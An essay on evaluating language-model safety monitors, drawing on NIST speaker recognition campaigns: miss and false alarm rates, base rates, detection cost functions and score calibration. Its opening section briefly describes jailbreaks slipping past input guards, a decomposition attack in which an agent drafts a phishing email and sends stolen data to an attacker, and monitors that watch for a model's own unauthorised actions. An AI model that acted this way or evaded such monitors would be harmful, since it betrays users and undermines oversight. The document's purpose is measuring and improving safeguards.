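# Community evaluation campaigns for AI safeguards, modelled on NIST detection benchmarks

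## Detecting rare events: errors, base rates and language-model monitors

An evaluation campaign is a scheduled, open test in which many teams run their systems on the same task and data, and a neutral host scores every system by one published rule. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, has run such campaigns since the late 1980s, first for speech recognition and later for tasks such as recognising speakers and faces. Several of them test detection, where a system must pick out the few items that matter from a long series. Companies that offer large language models to the public now have a detection problem too. They use monitors, which are separate systems that read a model's inputs, outputs or both and flag or block harmful ones. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) observe in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that published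 tests of these monitors are scattered and hard to compare. NIST's campaigns are an obvious place to look for a solution.

### What a monitor is and where it sits

Developers usually protect a language model in two layers. The first is training the model to refuse harmful requests, which Pramod and colleagues call brittle because attackers know so many ways past it. The second is a monitor that works outside the model. Many monitors are guard models, which are language models trained to label a text safe or unsafe under a written policy. Examples include Meta's Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team. Some monitors are much simpler. The automated tools listed in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) include blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known harmful files.

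*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an input guard, a monitor that classifies the user's prompt before the model writes anything. An input guard does not check the answer, which can still be harmful if a jailbreak (a prompt built to defeat the safeguards) got past the guard or an innocent request led the model into operational detail. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) presents an output guard for these cases. It gives each token of the answer (roughly a fragment of a word) a probability of being unsafe, so that the company running the model can cut the answer off partway.

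*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) defines the task of checking outputs as deciding whether a response is unsafe given the prompt. The guard therefore reads both texts and can mistakenly judge the prompt instead of the response. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports this failure in a guard its developers trained on conventionally structured data. That guard in effect graded the prompt, and it handled only 13.9% of matched pairs of safe and unsafe responses correctly.

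Some harms show up only over a whole conversation. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. Pramod and colleagues describe a case involving an agent, a language model that works in a loop and acts through software tools. The agent drafts an email to steal passwords at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A conversation can also look harmless without context from earlier ones, so OpenAI has a specially trained model write short notes on those. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor by its input, how often it produces a score and how it computes that score. Two monitors with different inputs are not really doing the same task, which complicates any ranking.

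Systems also respond to flags in different ways. When the classifiers described in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) flag a cybersecurity request, the system blocks it and passes it to a weaker model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) covers monitors that watch for unauthorised actions by the model itself. If one of them pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may have to review the action before the model continues. For customers who reach the model through their own software, the task stops. At OpenAI, trained staff also read flagged exchanges in context and may dismiss the flag, escalate it or ban the account. The company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. An operator can also just log the event. The consequences of a mistake depend on the response. A false flag sent to a reviewer takes up some of their time, but one that blocks a request may leave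 a nurse without an answer about a drug.

### Two errors and one threshold

In detection research, a trial is an item on which a system must give a score or decision. A trial that the system should flag is a target, and any other trial is a non-target. A miss is a target that the system does not flag, and a false alarm is a non-target that it does flag. The miss rate is the share of targets missed, and the false alarm rate (or false positive rate) is the share of non-targets flagged. Much confusion about detectors comes from forgetting that these two rates have different denominators.

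Most monitors produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the score counts as a flag. In an invented test set of 1,000 prompts, 100 are harmful, and a monitor scores each prompt between 0 and 1.

| Threshold | Targets flagged | Targets missed | Non-targets flagged | Non-targets passed | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 50 | 9 | 891 | 50% | 1% |
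| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 855 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 95 | 5 | 180 | 720 | 5% | 20% |

The three rows show the same monitor at different operating points, each of which is the pair of error rates that one threshold produces. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.2 catches 45 more harmful prompts but adds 171 false alarms.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of targets flagged against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen non-target, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Pramod and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.52 for one family of monitors on attacks hidden in the text that an agent's tools return.

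The AUC is convenient because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but this can also make it misleading. If straight lines join the three points in the table and the corners of the plot, the area under them is about 0.94. Of that area, 0.78 comes from the range where the monitor flags more than a fifth of all harmless prompts, and few operators could run a service with that many false alarms. Two monitors with equal AUCs can therefore differ a great deal at the low false alarm rates that matter in use.

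Anthropic has been fairly open about where it sets its thresholds. It sets its cybersecurity classifiers to flag some requests that are probably benign so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this "safety margin" much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. After researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the new classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging.

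Changing the threshold moves a monitor along its curve. A better monitor has a higher curve, with fewer misses at the same false alarm rate. Outsiders need both error rates to tell a better monitor from a changed threshold. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a retrained biology classifier cut the number of biology queries diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. But Anthropic had also rewritten the rules for what the classifier should catch, and on misses it reported only that the new version would still generally fire on harmful and dual-use research content. The drop could therefore reflect a better classifier, a looser threshold or narrower rules.

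### Why rarity changes the picture

When a disease is rare, most positive results from a screening test can be wrong, even if the test seldom flags healthy people. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, repeat an example from Germany's public health institute about a rapid coronavirus test that detects 80% of infected people and wrongly flags 2% of the uninfected. If 5 people in 10,000 are infected, the test finds 4 of them but also flags about 200 healthy people, so only 2% of the positive results are correct. If 1,000 people in 10,000 are infected, the same test finds 800 and wrongly flags 180, so nearly 82% of the positive results are correct.

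People find this hard, and medical training does not seem to help much. Hefter and colleagues gave eight such problems to 30 physicians and 56 students. Error rates on individual problems were as high as 93%, and the physicians did not score significantly better than the students. Common mistakes include reading the 80% as the chance that a person with a positive result is ill, and ignoring how rare the illness is. The sample is small, but Hefter and colleagues cite many earlier studies with the same result.

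The general rule is short. Write p for the target prior, the probability that a trial is a target, m for the miss rate and f for the false alarm rate. The share of flags that are correct, known as precision, is then

p(1 − m) / (p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f).

When p is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless f is tiny too. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied this reasoning to software that monitors computer systems for break-ins. He concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system, and that the rate it needs may sometimes be too low to achieve.

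The same holds for the invented monitor in the table. If it screens a million prompts at the middle threshold and 100 of them are harmful, it catches 80 and raises 49,995 false alarms, so about one flag in 626 is correct. For half of the flags to be correct at the same miss rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.008%. The assumed share of harmful prompts is one in 10,000, and the true share will differ between services and types of harm.

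Two popular summary scores, accuracy and F1, hide the problem because they depend on the mix of trials in the test set. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (the share of targets flagged). On a test set that is half harmful, the monitor at its middle threshold has an accuracy of 87.5% and an F1 of 0.86. On the set in the table, where a tenth of the prompts are harmful, accuracy rises to 93.5% and F1 falls to 0.71. In the stream of a million prompts, accuracy is 95% and F1 is 0.003, while a monitor that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 99.99%.

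An F1 score from a test set in which half the items are attacks is thus a poor guide to performance on a service where attacks are rare, and F1 scores from test sets with different shares of attacks are not comparable. Pramod and colleagues reject F1 for this reason and instead report the share of harmful conversations caught while the false alarm rate stays below 10%. This measure is sounder because miss and false alarm rates do not depend on how many targets the test set contains, but the 10% limit is generous. With one target in 10,000 trials, a monitor at that limit would raise about a thousand false alarms for every target. NIST goes further in its speaker recognition campaigns, combining both error rates with their costs and an assumed target prior in a detection cost function.

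### The evaluation campaign and its origin

A good metric is of little use if each team applies it to its own data and picks its threshold after seeing the answers. Evaluation campaigns are designed to prevent this. The host first publishes a plan that fixes the task, the rules and the metric. Teams receive development data to build and tune their systems, then run them on a test set whose answers the host keeps hidden. One scoring program grades every submission, and a workshop follows.

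NIST's speaker recognition evaluation series began in 1996. Under the *SRE24 Evaluation Plan*, teams in the 2024 round used the data, web platform and scoring software for free. Every team had to be represented at the workshop in Puerto Rico, and at least one of its member sites needed a record in an earlier evaluation or a reasonable entry in a related challenge. At the workshop, NIST presents the results, participants explain how their systems work, and their discussion helps shape the plan for the next round.

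The format came out of speech research funded by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. David Pallett of the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was called until 1988, set out the rules of an early round in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987). Texas Instruments had recorded speakers reading sentences from a naval planning task. About half of the recordings were for training and the rest for testing. Pallett's office selected 100 test sentences from ten speakers for systems meant to work with any voice, and another 100 from four speakers for systems trained on a single voice. It sent them to the two participants, Carnegie Mellon University and the research firm BBN, in the last week of February, shortly before the meeting at which both had to report. The rules forbade tuning a system through repeated runs on the test sentences.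 They also fixed spelling, so that "it's" had to come out as IT+S. Visitors also read 30 sentences aloud at each site as a live check, but the systems managed only three to five of them in the half hour allowed.

Pallett recorded several weaknesses in this first version. Each site could use its own scoring software. Both sites already had the full list of 2,200 sentences from which the test sentences came, and some of the grammars in their systems fitted that list. The rules also let a site rerun the test to compare algorithms, which Pallett conceded amounted to training on the test material and limited its future use. Four more rounds took place by the end of 1989.

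DARPA first adopted this arrangement as a protection against fraud, the linguist Mark Liberman wrote in the abstract of a 2011 talk at AAAS, the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. It let a sponsor check laboratories' claims, which it previously had no independent way to do. In Liberman's account, the larger benefits came as a surprise. Shared tasks made it easier for newcomers to enter the field and sped up communication between groups. The sponsor also had to keep paying for new data. According to Doddington, in *CSR Corpus Development*, the programme had used the naval recordings for five years when DARPA replaced them with a harder collection that had no limit on vocabulary. NIST described the aims of its 2024 speaker evaluation as measuring the state of the technology and giving researchers a common framework for trying out new ideas, and did not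 mention fraud.

Monitors are harder to evaluate than systems that transcribe read speech. A spoken sentence has roughly one correct transcript, but the correct label for a prompt depends on a policy, and companies write different policies. The most realistic test data are private conversations. The volunteers who read sentences aloud in 1987 were not trying to defeat the recogniser, whereas many of the people a monitor has to catch will study it and adapt. The reason to examine NIST's record is to work out which parts of the campaign format can still carry over to monitors and which need replacing.

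## Speaker recognition: how NIST set a cost function and an operating point

In its Speaker Recognition Evaluations, NIST had to decide how much weight to give a false alarm compared with a miss, and to publish that weighting before anyone ran a system. It has changed the weighting several times since 1996, once by a factor of about a hundred. The series therefore shows how to combine two error rates into one score and what happens when the host changes their relative weight.

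### The task and the teams

A system receives one or more recordings of a known person and must decide whether that person is speaking in a separate test recording. Each pairing of a known speaker with a test recording is a trial. Most of the material is ordinary telephone conversation, and the speakers do not read set text. In the 2010 core test, a system learned the voice from about five minutes of a call or from an interview of about three or eight minutes. By 2024, some test recordings held only five seconds of speech, and the speakers used Tunisian Arabic, French and English.

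Universities, companies and government laboratories took part. In 2010, 58 sites on five continents entered 113 systems in the compulsory core test (Martin and Greenberg, 2010, *The 2010 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation (SRE10)*). The 2021 round drew 15 teams from 23 sites, and companies led ten of the teams (Sadjadi, Greenberg and colleagues, 2022, *The 2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation*). Before entering that round, a team had to submit to NIST's separate leaderboard challenge on telephone speech.

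*Evaluating Automatic Speaker Recognition systems* (Gonzalez-Rodriguez, 2014) describes how NIST planned each round by weighing participants' suggestions against its sponsors' priorities, then collected speech under new conditions. For the 2024 round, NIST published the first version of its plan in June and released training and development data in July (NIST, 2024). Teams had about five weeks from late September to run their systems on their own computers and send back a score for every trial. NIST released the results a week after the final deadline, and only to teams that had submitted a proper system description.

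Because the teams had the test recordings, the rules restricted how they could use them. Nobody could listen to the recordings, and a system had to score each trial without using the other test recordings. NIST also left names off its published charts and barred teams from publicly comparing themselves with named rivals without consent. Przybocki, Martin and Le (2006) explain in *NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation Chronicles* that this lets sites try risky techniques without fear of public embarrassment.

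### From two error rates to one cost

Suppose an operator draws one trial at random from the stream that a system will face in use. With probability P_target it is a target. The system then misses it with probability P_miss, at a cost of C_miss. With probability 1 − P_target the trial is a non-target, which the system flags with probability P_fa, at a cost of C_fa. Adding the two gives the average cost per trial, which NIST calls the detection cost function:

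C = C_miss · P_miss · P_target + C_fa · P_fa · (1 − P_target).

In the early rounds NIST set the cost of a miss at 10, the cost of a false alarm at 1 and the target prior at 0.01. The function then becomes 0.1 · P_miss + 0.99 · P_fa. A system that misses 20% of targets and flags 5% of non-targets has a cost of 0.0695.

That number means little without something to compare it with, so NIST compares it with a system that ignores the recordings altogether. A system that never flags anything misses every target and raises no false alarms, so it costs C_miss · P_target, or 0.1. One that flags everything costs C_fa · (1 − P_target), or 0.99. NIST divides by the smaller of the two. With rare targets the smaller is nearly always the cost of never flagging, and dividing by it gives

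C_norm = P_miss + β · P_fa, where β = (C_fa / C_miss) · (1 − P_target) / P_target.

For the early values, β is 9.9, so the system above scores 0.20 + 9.9 × 0.05, or about 0.70. A perfect system scores 0. A system that scores 1 is no better than one that never flags, and a system that scores above 1 is worse.

β works as an exchange rate. At 9.9, one percentage point on the false alarm rate costs as much as 9.9 points on the miss rate. The costs and the prior affect the normalised score only through β, so different assumptions can lead to the same ranking. Targets at one in 100 with misses ten times as costly as false alarms give the same β as targets at about one in 11 with equal costs. The early rounds were thus less concerned with rarity than a prior of 0.01 suggests.

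The hypothetical monitor from the previous section shows how much depends on β. Its area under the ROC curve was about 0.94, which looks fairly good.

| Threshold | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Cost at β = 9.9 | Cost at β = 99 | Cost at β = 999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | 1% | 0.60 | 1.49 | 10.49 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 5% | 0.70 | 5.15 | 50.15 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 20% | 2.03 | 19.85 | 199.85 |

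At a β of 9.9, the monitor is worth running at either of the two higher thresholds. At a β of 99, running it at any of the three thresholds is worse than not running it, and an operator would need a much stricter threshold or a better monitor.

### How the parameters changed

The table gives the values for rounds in which NIST changed them or kept them for long.

| Round | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Assumed target prior | β |
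|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early rounds, including 1999 and 2006 | 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 9.9 |
| 2010, core test and one other | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 999 |
| 2010, remaining seven tests | 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 9.9 |
| 2016 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 and 0.005 | 99 and 199 |
| 2021 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 and 0.05 | 99 and 19 |
| 2024 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 and 0.005 | 99 and 199 |

NIST used the first set of values in its 1999 plan and kept it for about a decade. The values changed sharply in 2010, when NIST assigned equal costs to a single miss and a single false alarm but assumed 999 non-targets for every target. A system with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would therefore score about 1 even if it missed no targets. Martin and Greenberg put the best operating points under the new function at false alarm rates between 0.01% and 0.1%. Doddington (2012), in *The role of score calibration in speaker recognition*, calls this region the one of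 interest for intelligence applications. Low rates matter there because an analyst who searches a million calls for one voice gets about 10,000 false leads at a false alarm rate of 1%, and about 100 at 0.01%.

NIST (2010) kept the old values in its cost function for seven of the nine tests and also computed the old cost on the two that changed, so that anyone could compare the new round with earlier ones.

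In *Report on performance results in the NIST 2010 speaker recognition evaluation*, Greenberg, Martin and colleagues (2011) found lower false alarm rates in many of the systems and suggested that the new measure may have helped to focus research there. The measure's effect is uncertain because false alarm rates had also fallen sharply without any change of metric. Przybocki and colleagues compared the best systems of 2004 and 2005, both judged at a β of 9.9, and found that the false alarm rate at a 10% miss rate had dropped about fifteenfold in one year. To check whether the newer recordings were just easier, a couple of sites ran their 2004 systems on the 2005 data. The results suggested that easier data explained only a small part of the gain. Rerunning old systems is an easy and useful way to separate progress from easier data, but it cannot show how much of the progress a new metric caused.

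There is better evidence that the 2010 parameters changed how teams worked. *ABC system description for NIST SRE 2010*, from a joint team of the company Agnitio, Brno University of Technology and the Canadian institute CRIM, records that the team enlarged its own development trial lists to get more than 30 false alarms at the new operating point. With fewer than 30, calibration (the fit between a system's scores and the thresholds computed for them) generally broke down. The subtitle of *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013), a software package for such systems, includes the phrase "Surviving the New DCF" (detection cost function). The toolkit computes costs efficiently over a range of operating points and handles very large lists of trials.

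In its 2016 evaluation, NIST scored every system at two operating points and averaged the results (NIST 2016). The two values of β, 99 and 199, were far above the early value but well below the 2010 one. A false alarm rate of 0.1% added 0.10 to the score at one point and 0.20 at the other, so a system could make some false alarms and still be useful. NIST also computed the cost separately for groups of trials, split by the speaker's sex, the language and whether the phone number matched, and averaged across the groups. Averaging this way matters when the groups differ in size. In the 2021 audio test, about 4.8 million of the non-target trials used for the main score had women's voices and about 400,000 had men's, so a single pooled error rate would mostly have measured performance on women.

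In 2021 NIST further reduced the weight on false alarms by replacing the prior of 0.005 with 0.05, for which β is only 19. In 2024 it returned to the 2016 values. *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025) reports that this round also added shorter test recordings and recordings with several speakers. Eleven teams from 26 sites took part. The main audio findings were that unrestricted training data brought significant gains and that systems built on a single model competed well with combinations of several. When a host changes the recordings and the cost function together, it is hard to tell what caused a change in the scores.

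### Why the assumed prior is not the share of targets in the test

The 2010 cost function assumed one target per thousand trials, but targets made up about 2.3% of the core test's trials in the condition for ordinary telephone calls (708 targets and 29,665 non-targets). NIST warned in a footnote that its assumed prior was "definitely not the same" as the share in the test data. The 2021 audio test had 132,038 target trials among about six million, or 2.2%, while its cost function assumed 1% at one operating point and 5% at the other.

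NIST deliberately let the prior in its cost function differ from the share of targets in the test set. Since neither error rate depends on the mix of trials, the host can measure each on as many trials as it needs and apply the prior afterwards as a weight. Przybocki and colleagues say the prior reflects possible applications and need not match the data. Matching the mix to the prior would also be wasteful. With 708 targets and a prior of 0.001, NIST would have needed about 707,000 non-targets for that one condition. If it had kept the total near 30,000, about 30 trials would have been targets, too few to measure a miss rate well.

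In the telephone condition, non-targets outnumbered targets by about 42 to one, so a team that set its threshold to minimise the number of mistakes on the test set would in effect be using a β of 42. The official β was 999, which called for a far stricter threshold.

Reweighting by the prior cannot correct for non-target trials that are too easy. Telling a man's voice from a woman's is easy, so a test full of such trials would understate the false alarm rate. NIST therefore paired speakers only with others of the same sex. A host that tests monitors must similarly choose which harmless prompts to include, since a monitor is much less likely to flag a question about the weather by mistake than a question about drug doses.

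### The equal error rate and the DET curve

NIST chose not to rank systems by equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally frequent. Many researchers summarize a detector with this measure, which is easy to explain and requires no costs or prior. Przybocki and colleagues give two reasons for NIST's choice. First, NIST cared about operating points where false alarms are much rarer than misses, and the equal error rate describes a different part of the curve. Second, the equal error rate assumes a perfectly placed threshold, because the tester finds the threshold afterwards with the answers known, and NIST wanted to penalize teams for choosing a bad one.

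Two invented systems illustrate the first problem. The table gives each system's lowest cost among the three operating points listed.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal error rate | 4% | 6% |
| Miss rate at a 1% false alarm rate | 10% | 20% |
| Miss rate at a 0.1% false alarm rate | 60% | 30% |
| Lowest cost at β = 9.9 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Lowest cost at β = 99 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

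System A has the lower equal error rate and scores better at NIST's early β. At a β of 99, System B scores clearly better because it still detects most targets when false alarms must be very rare.

*Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?* (2021) defends the equal error rate as a limit on how often a system will be wrong. If the scores are perfectly calibrated and the user sets the threshold for the true prior probability of a target, P, the expected share of wrong decisions is at most the smallest of the equal error rate, P and 1 − P. A user of System A can therefore expect no more than four errors in 100 trials, whatever the prior. This guarantee is useful when targets are common, but NIST had rare targets in mind. When one trial in 1,000 is a target, P already limits the error rate to 0.1%, which a system that never flags anything would meet, so the equal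 error rate adds nothing.

A single number describes only one point on the curve, so NIST also publishes plots. In the 1996 evaluation it introduced the detection error tradeoff (DET) curve. *The DET Curve in Assessment of Detection Task Performance* (Martin, Doddington and colleagues, 1997) explains how it differs from the ROC curve. Both axes show error rates, with false alarms along the bottom and misses up the side, so lower and further left is better. The scale also differs, because on a ROC plot the curves of good systems crowd into one corner and are hard to tell apart. The DET plot places each error rate at the number of standard deviations from the mean where a normal distribution's tail of that size begins. An error rate of 50% sits at zero, 16% about one standard deviation away, 2.3% about two and 0.13% about three. The step from 2.3% to 0.13% therefore takes up about as much space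 as the step from 50% to 16%.

If target and non-target scores both follow normal distributions, the curve is a straight line, and Martin and colleagues found that the curves of real systems were usually close to straight over much of the range. They also marked two points on each curve, one for the lowest cost the system could have reached and one for the decisions it actually submitted. A gap between the two means the team set its threshold badly. The early plots stopped at an error rate of 0.05%, which the group called a somewhat arbitrary limit, and would have left out part of the region that mattered in 2010.

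A DET curve pools trials from all the known speakers, so a given score has to mean the same thing for each speaker. Martin and colleagues considered drawing a curve for each speaker and averaging the curves, but preferred to pool because they thought many applications need a common scale. A monitor that covers fraud, weapons and self-harm also needs a common scale if its operator wants one threshold for all three.

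### How many trials a low error rate needs

A false alarm rate of 0.01% means one error in 10,000 non-target trials. A system with that rate could easily make no errors or three in a test of that size, so the test would give a poor estimate of the rate. *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) describes George Doddington's rule of thumb that a test must produce at least 30 errors for the tester to be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the observed one.

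The rule holds because, when errors are rare and independent, their number varies from test to test with a standard deviation of about its square root. For 30 errors that is about 5.5. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side, which is 9 errors, or 30% of 30. So if a system makes 30 errors in 3,000 independent trials, its true error rate probably lies between 0.7% and 1.3%. According to Mansfield and Wayman, narrowing the interval to 10% either way takes at least 260 errors, while an interval of 50% either way takes only 11.

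The reliability of a measured error rate depends on the number of errors observed, so the test has to grow as systems improve or as the operating point moves to a lower false alarm rate. Target rates of 1% for misses and 0.1% for false alarms require 3,000 target trials and 30,000 non-target trials. At a false alarm rate of 0.01%, the lower end of the range that mattered in 2010, the test needs 300,000 non-target trials. The 2010 core test had around 30,000 in several of its conditions. Participating sites asked for more, and NIST supplied an extended test with about 300,000 per condition where it could. This raised the total number of trials from 570,176 to 6,451,524. The basic test of 2004 had about 26,000 trials.

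Pairing recordings in new ways made this practical, since any two recordings of different people form a non-target trial. Target trials are scarcer because they need two recordings of the same person. In the condition where people spoke softly into a room microphone, the extended test still had only 290 target trials and 70,500 non-target trials. A system with a 10% miss rate would make about 29 misses there, just short of Doddington's minimum, and at a 0.01% false alarm rate it would make about seven false alarms.

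NIST had less evidence than its large trial counts suggest, because the rule of 30 assumes independent trials and the main new collection in 2010 covered only 430 speakers, each of whom appeared in many pairs. One person whose voice resembles many others can cause a cluster of false alarms. Mansfield and Wayman warn that ten trials from each of 100 people are worth less than one trial from each of 1,000, and they advise testers to recruit as many people as practical before collecting more from each. Similarly, testing a monitor on a thousand rewordings of one jailbreak would provide less evidence than testing it on a thousand different jailbreaks.

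### Are the chosen costs arbitrary?

NIST assumed that a missed speaker does ten times the harm of a false alarm. Nobody had measured this ratio, and NIST chose a different one in 2010. Systems A and B swap ranks when β changes from 9.9 to 99, so whoever sets the parameters can partly decide which system wins. Przybocki and colleagues accept that the values are "inherently application specific". Gonzalez-Rodriguez gives three examples, and no single β suits them all. A convenient login that attracts few impostors should rarely turn away its real users, a high-security door should almost never admit a stranger, and a search through a huge archive will meet very few targets. NIST warned on its 2010 results page that it had chosen its metrics to support research, and that readers should not take the scores as a sign of how well systems would do in applications.

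I would not count this against cost functions in particular, since other summary scores weigh the two errors as well.

The equal error rate also implies a weighting of misses against false alarms, set by where the DET curve crosses the diagonal, and the weighting in F1 depends on the mix of trials in the test set. Publishing β, the weight on false alarms relative to misses, at least lets critics see the assumption and recompute the score with a different value.

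Scoring at two operating points makes the result depend less on the choice of either one. With the 2021 β values of 19 and 99, System A is slightly better at the first point (0.29 against 0.32) but much worse at the second (0.70 against 0.40), so System B has the better average. A second point helps less when it is close to the first. The 2016 and 2024 values of β differ only by a factor of two, and System B is better at both, so the average would not show that System A is better where targets are more common.

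The DET curve does show this, because the two curves cross. A reader with other costs can apply a different β to the error rates along each curve and find the better system. But NIST does not name the teams on its charts, so an outsider who finds the best curve for a given purpose cannot tell whose system it is unless the team says so. The curve also shows only which pairs of error rates a system can reach, so an operator still has to find the threshold that produces the right pair on new recordings.

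## Speaker recognition: how NIST made systems calibrate their scores

Two teams could submit the same system, with identical DET curves, and still get very different detection costs because one set its threshold badly. To penalise badly set thresholds, NIST at first asked teams for decisions, and later for scores that anyone could turn into decisions.

### From decisions to likelihood ratios

Between 1997 and 2010, teams had to submit a yes/no decision and a score for every trial. Niko Brümmer and Edward de Villiers of Agnitio explain in *The BOSARIS Toolkit* that NIST computed its main cost from the decisions and used the scores for DET curves and secondary measures. A team could do well by finding one threshold that suited NIST's published costs. Its result did not show whether the scores would lead to good decisions for a user with different costs.

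NIST began to encourage teams to submit each score as a log-likelihood ratio. This is the natural logarithm of how much more probable the evidence is if the trial is a target than if it is not. A score of 0 means the evidence is equally probable either way, and a score of 4.6 means it is about 99 times as probable for a target. Most teams accepted the idea, so NIST (2012) made these scores compulsory and stopped collecting decisions.

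A likelihood ratio reflects only the evidence in the recordings. The probability that a trial is a target also depends on the target prior, which differs between users, so each user combines the ratio with their own prior.

### Why the right threshold is log β

On average, flagging a trial is the cheaper choice when

P(target | score) · C_miss ≥ P(non-target | score) · C_fa.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that the trial is a target, given its score, are the prior odds P_target / (1 − P_target) multiplied by the likelihood ratio r. Substituting this and rearranging gives

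r ≥ (C_fa / C_miss) · (1 − P_target) / P_target.

The right-hand side is β, the weight on false alarms in the normalised cost function. The user should therefore flag every trial whose log-likelihood ratio is at least log β. That threshold is 2.29 when β is 9.9, 4.60 when it is 99 and 6.91 when it is 999. Since NIST chooses β, it can apply the threshold to every team's scores without input from the teams.

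The rule works only if the ratios are correct. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (van Leeuwen and Brümmer, 2013) defines calibration as the condition that the likelihood ratio of the likelihood ratio is the likelihood ratio. For example, if a system is calibrated, ratios near 99 turn up about 99 times as often among target trials as among non-target trials. The tester has to check this on labelled trials that the developers did not use, because a system can easily pass the check on its own training data.

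### Actual cost, minimum cost and calibration loss

The actual cost is the normalised detection cost at the threshold fixed in advance, which has been log β since 2012. The minimum cost is the lowest possible with the same scores, at a threshold the host finds afterwards using the correct answers. The difference between the two is the calibration loss.

Van Leeuwen and Brümmer prove that if a calibrated system's non-target scores follow a normal distribution, its target scores must too. The two distributions have the same spread and opposite means, and the variance is twice the target mean. For example, a hypothetical calibrated system could have target scores that average 8 and non-target scores that average −8, both with a standard deviation of 4. Its equal error rate would be 2.3%. The example then adds 2 to every score.

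| β | Threshold log β | Minimum cost, before and after | Actual cost after adding 2 | Calibration loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 2.29 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| 99 | 4.60 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 999 | 6.91 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| 9,999 | 9.21 | 0.70 | 1.14 | 0.44 |

Before the scores are shifted, the actual cost equals the minimum cost in every row. Adding 2 to every score doesn't reorder the trials, so the DET curve and the minimum cost stay the same. But the system then overstates every likelihood ratio by a factor of e², or about 7.4. At a β of 99, the best threshold moves from 4.60 to 6.60, while NIST still applies 4.60. The miss rate falls from 20% to 9%, but the false alarm rate rises about fivefold, from 0.08% to 0.40%. The same shift does more damage as targets become rarer, and with equal costs for misses and false alarms and one target in 10,000 trials, the shifted system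 is worse than one that never flags anything.

*The BOSARIS Toolkit* contains a similar demonstration with synthetic scores. Brümmer and de Villiers took correct log-likelihood ratios and added 2, subtracted 2, doubled them or halved them. The first three changes made the system worse than no system at some operating points. Halving the scores did not, although it wasted some of the evidence by understating it.

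I think NIST was right to rank systems by the actual cost, even though this penalises a fault that subtracting 2 would fix. An operator can find that correction only with labelled trials from its own service, including enough targets, and those are hard to collect when targets are rare. Brümmer and de Villiers acknowledge that researchers in the early stages of building a system usually care only about its potential, which the minimum cost measures. NIST reports both costs, so readers can still see when a system ranks trials well but has a bad threshold.

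### Testing every threshold at once

When the host tests at a single known operating point, requiring likelihood ratios changes very little. A team whose raw scores work best with a threshold of 3 can subtract 3 from each score, add log β and submit the result. The scores are then calibrated at that point but may be wrong everywhere else. In 2012 NIST scored systems at two operating points, with β values of 99 and 999, partly to make calibration matter over a wider range. A team then had to scale its scores as well as shift them, but those two adjustments are still enough to fit two known thresholds.

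Brümmer argued for testing calibration at all operating points. His 2006 article with Johan du Preez, which NIST's plans cite, has the phrase "application-independent evaluation" in its title. Since costs and priors matter only through β, every user who makes a yes/no decision has some value of β. A tester can vary β across the whole range, using log β as the threshold and recording the cost at each value. A system that does well across the range can serve users unknown to the host. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer add that a forensic expert can report the likelihood ratio itself as evidence and leave the decision to others.

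To summarise the whole range in one number, NIST adopted a measure called C_llr as a secondary metric. If r is the likelihood ratio a system gives a trial, then

C_llr = ½ · [average of log₂(1 + 1/r) over targets + average of log₂(1 + r) over non-targets].

A target with a ratio of 99 adds 0.014 to the sum in the first average, while a target with a ratio of 1/99 adds 6.6, so C_llr penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A system that provides no information gives every trial a ratio of 1. Every logarithm is then log₂ 2 = 1, so C_llr is exactly 1. A perfect system approaches 0, and a badly calibrated one can score above 1.

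The formula is equivalent to an average over thresholds. With both costs set to 1, a system's expected error rate at the threshold log β can be plotted against the logarithm of the prior odds. C_llr is the area under this curve divided by the area under the no-information system's curve. In the invented example, adding 2 to every score raises C_llr from about 0.09 to about 0.14.

C_llr also has a minimum version, computed from the best likelihood ratios that can be assigned without changing the order of the trials. An algorithm called pool adjacent violators finds these ratios using the correct answers. The difference between C_llr and its minimum is the calibration loss over all operating points.

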